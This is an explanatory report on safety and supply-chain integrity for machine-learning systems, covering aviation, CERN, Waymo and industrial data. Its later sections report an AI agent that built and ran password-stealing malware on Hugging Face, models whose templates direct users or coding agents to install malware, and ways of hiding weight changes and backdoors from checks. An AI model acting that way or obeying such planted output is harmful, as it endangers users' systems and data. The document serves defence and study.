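Diverse redundancy tries to avoid this by using components that work in different ways. A car can combine a camera with radar, which works better in fog, and an airline can compare a network's estimate with a simple formula for wear. The components may still share a map, power supply or mistaken requirement. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw's *ML meets aerospace* describes aviation safety with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes that the other layers are meant to cover. In the example above, fog makes a hole in the same place in both layers.

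### Human override

Many systems rely on a person to notice a mistake and take over, but some emergencies leave too little time. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed the student three times to recover, while the cockpit issued its own warnings. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a simple automatic system that served as the fallback for the incapacitated pilot, took over at about the time of the third call and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

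People are also bad at watching for rare events. In experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, volunteers watched a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing more of them. If a model makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, someone who supervises it for 2,000 hours a year would have to stay alert for about two errors a year.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not correctly predicted her path. The operator was looking at a phone and did not brake in time. A calculation that treated the operator as an independent monitor with a 1% miss rate would have greatly underestimated the risk.

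Human checks work better when people have enough time, their own source of information and a reason to look every time. A mechanic who inspects each bearing before deciding whether to replace it has all three. The mechanic loses this advantage if the airline inspects only the bearings that a model flags.

Letting operators switch off an automatic system has mixed effects. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an off switch was important in gaining pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. But a pilot who has turned the system off has no automatic protection if they lose consciousness.

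### Neural controllers at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring the use of neural networks to steer particle beams, align equipment in the Large Hadron Collider, correct readings from radiation monitors and regulate a cooling tower (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*).

In the cooling-tower project, a network learned to imitate a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the tower. Engineers then formally verified selected properties of the network. For example, to find out whether it could ever choose a fan speed within a certain range, they could ask a verifier to prove that it never does. A counterexample would be an input for which the network chooses such a speed.

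This property concerns a single decision, but a controller's decisions affect its later inputs. Suppose the water warms by 2 degrees a minute without cooling, and a verifier proves that the network always sets cooling to at least 1 degree per minute when the water is above 50 degrees. The network can meet that requirement with every decision while the water still warms by 1 degree a minute and reaches a 60-degree limit ten minutes later. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the network together with a model of the tower over time.

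Fink and colleagues compare six kinds of verification method and conclude that none covers every case. The methods that scale best to large networks examine one decision at a time, while those that cover feedback scale less well. They also find that control engineers, safety engineers and specialists in formal methods describe requirements differently, so these groups often have to revise a specification several times before a program can check it.

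IEC 61511, the main safety standard for the process industry, does not yet address neural networks in safety systems. Fink and colleagues leave runtime monitoring to future work and report few results of their own. The CERN projects therefore show how engineers can state and check requirements, but not how well a protected controller performs over years of use.

### A driverless-car service

Waymo operates driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. It limits them to certain areas, where they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Before expanding, Waymo runs trials on closed courses and then on public roads.

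Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
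| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

There were about three serious crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Three is too few for a precise rate, but chance could not plausibly explain such a large difference. Injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo's analysts adjust the benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are missing from the records. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

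An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

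Together, these results are strong evidence that the cars crash less often than people do on the city streets where they operate. They provide much less evidence about freeways, which the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison leaves out.

Waymo's cars repeatedly failed on freeways in 2026. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing recurring incidents despite earlier corrective measures. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent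 hazard" warning*).

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second time that year the company had halted them in California. Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole fleet, while *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) cites a report of 3,871. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

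Waymo said the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in its crash statistics, however dangerous they were for road workers. The incidents also show how failures can be correlated across a fleet. When one human driver misreads a barrier, other drivers may still read it correctly, but thousands of cars with the same software may all make the same mistake.

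The freeway ban restricts the operational design domain, and it is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map. Waymo would lose less business if its cars avoided only the closed lanes, but the cars would have to recognise those lanes reliably.

### Safety cases

Companies can combine proofs, test results, monitors and operating limits into one argument, called a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 requires this kind of argument for AI in cars. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

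Engineers start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applied reusable patterns of this kind to the ACAS Xu networks. For the simplified collision-avoidance system with a safety net, part of the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system gives the tables' advice at every grid point | A comparison at every point |
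| The nearest grid point's advice is also safe between points | Simulated encounters, but no proof |
| The tables' advice avoids collisions | Simulations and flight tests of the original logic |
| The aircraft runs the networks and exceptions that engineers checked | Matching hashes and tests on the aircraft's computer |

Setting out the argument this way shows that the complete comparison supports only one of the four claims. Reviewers can then look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Luettig and colleagues found several when they examined a learned system that identifies devices connected to an aircraft's computers.

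Critics object that a long, orderly safety case can make untested assumptions look like established facts. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet already had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that preparing the safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise.

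A safety case that rests on many assumptions can also be doubtful even if each one is plausible. If it depends on 20 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A claim of one failure in a billion hours means little if there is about an 18% chance that at least one assumption behind it is false, even though a false assumption does not always cause an accident.

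Operators can test some assumptions after a system enters service. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and it said corrected software had been running on all affected cars since 17 November. A safety case that treated the problem as solved would have relied on that update. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator began examining the update in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after it.

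## Controls on data in industrial systems

Runtime monitors and fallbacks act only after a model has made a mistake, so operators also try to keep false data out of the model. No single control can do this, because a training record passes through many people and programs before it affects the model's weights.

In one record from the airline's bearing data, a sensor measures a vibration of 0.3 at a load of 1.0. Months later, the workshop finds that the bearing lasted another 900 hours, and the reading and the lifetime together become a training example.

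### Collecting the reading

If a mechanic mounts the sensor badly, it may record 0.15 instead of 0.3. The computer that gathers readings from several sensors may also convert units wrongly and turn 0.3 into 300.

Engineers usually start with a schema, which lists the name, type, unit and permitted range of each field. A program compares every record with the schema and flags any that don't fit. If the permitted range for vibration is −0.5 to 5, the program flags a reading of 300 but accepts an incorrect reading of 0.15 from a faulty sensor. A narrower range would not help, because 0.15 is a normal reading for a sound bearing. Engineers need a second sensor or regular calibration to find this fault.

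*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes checks that hundreds of Google product teams ran on several petabytes of production data a day. In one example, a software change makes a feature equal −1 whenever a lookup fails. The training program accepts −1 as an ordinary whole number, and the model keeps working, but slightly less well. The faulty records then become training data for the next version. A schema that requires a positive value would catch the error at the first step. Google's experience shows that such checks are practical on a very large scale, but it does not show what share of errors they miss.

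A signature added close to the sensor reveals only changes made after signing. A provenance record helps more once someone discovers a faulty sensor. Suppose an airline's workshop finds in September that one sensor has been loose since March. If every record includes its sensor and date, the airline can remove the few hundred records from that sensor since March and keep the rest. Otherwise, it has to distrust everything collected since March.

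### Checking the labels

A clerk may enter a bearing's lifetime as 90 hours instead of 900. Errors can also arise when the database records every removal as a failure, because airlines replace many bearings on a schedule while they still work. A bearing that could have run for 2,000 hours then gets a label of 900, and the estimator learns lifetimes that are too short. A schema catches neither error because 90 and 900 are both within any reasonable range.

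Label errors are common even in reference datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten well-known datasets. A program flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a model's confident predictions. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The table shows five of the datasets.

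| Test set | Labels | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| Sound clips (AudioSet) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten datasets were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody rechecked the labels that the program had not flagged. On average, only about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so a company that automatically deleted every flagged record would lose many correctly labeled ones, including the unusual cases that are most useful for training.

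These errors can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the photographs or the small colour pictures, but larger networks had learned to reproduce more of the systematic labelling mistakes. On the photographs, a small network would overtake a larger one on the corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled examples rose by 6%. Many companies' datasets may well be that noisy.

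An airline would find its labels harder to audit than labels on photographs, which workers can check by looking at the photographs again. A vibration recording doesn't show when the bearing later failed, and the bearing may be scrap by the time of the audit. The auditor needs an independent source, such as the workshop's inspection report.

Audits also find common errors much more easily than rare deliberate ones. If someone falsified 50 of 100,000 records, an auditor who checks 300 has about a 14% chance of seeing any of the falsified ones.

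### Storage, versions and training

Once the record is in a database, an intruder or an employee could change it. Limiting access reduces the number of people who can do this, and the airline can let most programs add records but not alter old ones. The NSA guidance on AI data security recommends storing every lasting change as a new entry that documents what changed.

Dataset versioning lets engineers find out later exactly which data a model learned from. A program hashes every file, lists the hashes, and then hashes the list. Engineers need to record only this final hash in the training log to identify the whole dataset, even if it contains 100,000 records.

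Under the NSA guidance, developers should also verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database. The check protects against changes made outside the approved route, but it will still pass if an engineer with the right permissions approves a bad correction.

Stored versions of the data also let the airline retrain from a trusted copy. Suppose it keeps monthly copies and discovers in September that false records have been entering since March. It can return to the February copy and lose six months of data, or use provenance records to remove only the suspect entries. Either way, it needs to know when the false records began. If the first one actually entered in January, the February copy contains it too. The retrained model also needs its own tests because it is a new model.

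The code that prepares the data also needs protection, since one altered line could halve every vibration value. Programmers can sign each change they make to code, but few do. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted 5.87 billion recorded changes in public software projects and found signatures on 17.59% of them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that only 82 of 1,723 contributors to leading machine-learning projects, fewer than 5%, had signed anything. These figures concern public code rather than factory data, but developers have had tools for signing code much longer than for signing datasets and models, so signing datasets and models is probably no more common.

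### Releasing the model

A developer normally signs a finished model by signing a list of its files' hashes, but the signed files are often not the ones that run. To fit a model onto a smaller computer, engineers quantise it, rounding each weight (for example, from 0.337 to 0.3) so that it takes fewer bits to store. Third parties often quantise public language models, and the developer's signature does not cover the new files.

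In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could check such a conversion by repeating it and comparing the files. They examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of converted models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. None recorded everything a checker would need, partly because the file format has no field for the software settings and processor used in the conversion.

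Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another. Publishers could therefore make many conversions checkable by publishing slightly more information. Conventional software is much more reproducible. In continuous tests, over 96% of the packages in the Debian operating system come out identical when rebuilt.

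The conversions differ because of rounding, which also affects verifiers. The converter searches for the best step size, and a tiny difference in arithmetic can change its choice and therefore the stored file. Liu and Tsai found a setting that removed the differences on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Without that setting, a checker has to allow small differences, which an attacker can exploit. In their tests, scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding, and their statistical test missed a targeted change. An exact comparison would catch both kinds of change, but not a backdoor already present in the original weights.

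A manufacturer that converts its own bearing estimator has an easier task because it can record the settings, then test and sign the converted version.

A release may also contain more than weights, such as the template that arranges a user's words before a language model processes them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign only part of a release, so anyone who can edit the template can change the model's behaviour without invalidating a signature. Signing the whole release, and checking it whenever the model runs, exposes such edits.

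### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes fields for a dataset's origin, collection, preprocessing and known noise, and for a model's training settings, limitations and biases. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends binding a dataset to the list cryptographically instead of including it, so the data can stay secret. For example, a supplier could list the hash of its bearing data, and an auditor who later saw the data could confirm that they had not changed.

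Most public models come with too little information to fill in an AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate these bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Basic fields such as a serial number were always present, but only 73% of the bills included a licence, 39% a dataset and 25% training settings. Only 211 models had a description with real content.

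The tool could use only records that publishers had put online, so private suppliers may keep better ones. A dataset also counts as present in the figures if the list merely names it. A customer who learns that a model was trained on "bearing data, 2019 to 2024" still can't tell whether anyone altered the records or whether the labels are correct.

### Two incidents on a model hub

In late November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Two came from one account, which had hidden a Windows remote-control program inside the model files. The program was harmless until the account changed the models' templates on 26 November, after which the models' output instructed users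 to run it. The other three models were designed to make AI coding agents download harmful software. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then disabled the files, but a copy of one model remained available on another site.

The hub's screening had failed, since the files stayed online until an outsider reported them. Hashes and signatures would not have helped, because users received exactly what the account had published. Pinning, which means keeping one tested version instead of accepting updates automatically, would have helped only partly. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that earlier downloads already contained the hidden program but not the change that activated it. A careful user could therefore have tested the first version and approved it without seeing anything wrong. Nobody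 has established how many computers were infected, and the number of downloads does not measure this.

In the second incident, on 24 November, the security company JFrog found a fake language model whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the malware and ran it on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload. The program posted the stolen data back to Hugging Face, including the agent's own credentials, which helped JFrog work out what had happened. Five hours later, the same account published another fake model under a new name, and Hugging Face's automatic screening did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

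The screening missed a malicious upload here too. One of the program's routes also depended on users letting the loading software run code supplied with a model. An operator can close that route by refusing any model that needs such permission.

Confirmed cases are rare, with five in more than three million repositories. Other scans produce very different counts because they check for different things. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) flagged 23 of 77,974 models as suspicious. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) started from 16,977 flagged models and found references to them in 5,040 code repositories, though the most frequently used model was a harmless Hugging Face test model. Developers had also built 419 other models on 136 of the flagged ones, so a problem in one model can spread to others whose users have never heard of the original.

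Both incidents involved malicious programs, which are easier to scan for than backdoors in the weights. An airline that buys its estimator from an established supplier is much less exposed to anonymous uploads, but it depends on whatever public models and code the supplier used.

### Drift alarms in operation

After release, the estimator receives new readings every day, and some may later become training data. A drift alarm compares these readings with a reference and alerts staff when the two differ too much.

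The choice of reference affects which changes an alarm detects. Suppose the average vibration across 100 bearings is normally 0.3, and random variation moves the daily average by about 0.02. An alarm that sounds when the average is more than 0.06 from the reference will give about one false alarm a year. Suppose also that ageing sensors, or an attacker, lower every reading by another 0.001 each day. If the reference is the average of the previous seven days, the gap stays near 0.004, too small to trigger the alarm, even after 200 days, when the readings are too low by 0.2. With a fixed reference from a trusted period, the gap reaches 0.06 after 60 days. But a fixed reference also triggers the alarm when the bearings really do vibrate less, for example because the airline has fitted new ones.

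Staff also can't tell the cause from an alarm alone. The NSA guidance offers a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This may help staff decide what to investigate first, but it's a weak test, because a patient attacker can imitate drift, as in the example, and innocent changes can be abrupt. The guidance itself lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift. The airline can find the cause only by examining some sensors and bearings.

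### What governments ask of operators

The NSA guidance, published in May 2025, is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including operators of critical infrastructure. Besides provenance tracking, hashes and signatures, it recommends that they encrypt data, restrict access by sensitivity, erase old drives securely and reassess the risks regularly. It also suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. Such a certificate offers limited assurance because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier who never checked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

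The guidance suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments showed that this does little to prevent a simple backdoor and can strengthen one.

Nine agencies from seven countries followed in December 2025 with CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to:

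- check first whether an established, simpler technology would do the job;
- find out from vendors where AI is built into their products, and get a bill of materials;
- send data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving that system permanent access back in;
- keep a list of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and define a known good state to restore from backup;
- make sure that conventional automation or manual control can take over.

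The third request is the most valuable for security because it still works if the model is corrupted. An attacker who controls a maintenance model outside the network can make it give bad advice but cannot use the connection to reach the machines. The agencies also advise training staff to check a model's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

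CISA illustrates the process with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan requires protected data, a log of every change and few false alarms, and sets a target of 25% less downtime. The only risk it lists is that the operator might replace equipment too early. For the airline, leaving a worn bearing in service is worse. False records that make bearings look healthier than they are would cause this error, and at first they might appear to reduce downtime.

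The document is voluntary. It acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment, so operators who want to follow the document have to work out many of the details themselves.

### Deliberate attacks in aviation certification

Aviation has binding rules, but they were designed for accidental errors. In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* warned that the planned machine-learning standards did not cover deliberate attacks, and that no current guidance protected against data poisoning. Existing cybersecurity standards cover aircraft software, and European rules require design and maintenance organisations to protect their operations. The association considered both insufficient, because an attacker can corrupt a model through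 its training data or training environment long before it reaches an aircraft. It found no standards for securing machine-learning applications on the ground, where an airline might well run a bearing estimator.

The association urged the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee to include protections in the first issue of its standard. It warned that without them, applicants might be unable to show that their systems are secure, and authorities could not then approve those systems.

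Nearly three years later, the draft of that first issue still leaves security out. EUROCAE plans a separate report, but its title describes an assessment of concerns, so it will probably explain the threats without setting objectives that a developer must meet. Until a standard sets such objectives, each manufacturer has to agree with its authority on what evidence would show that nobody tampered with the training data.
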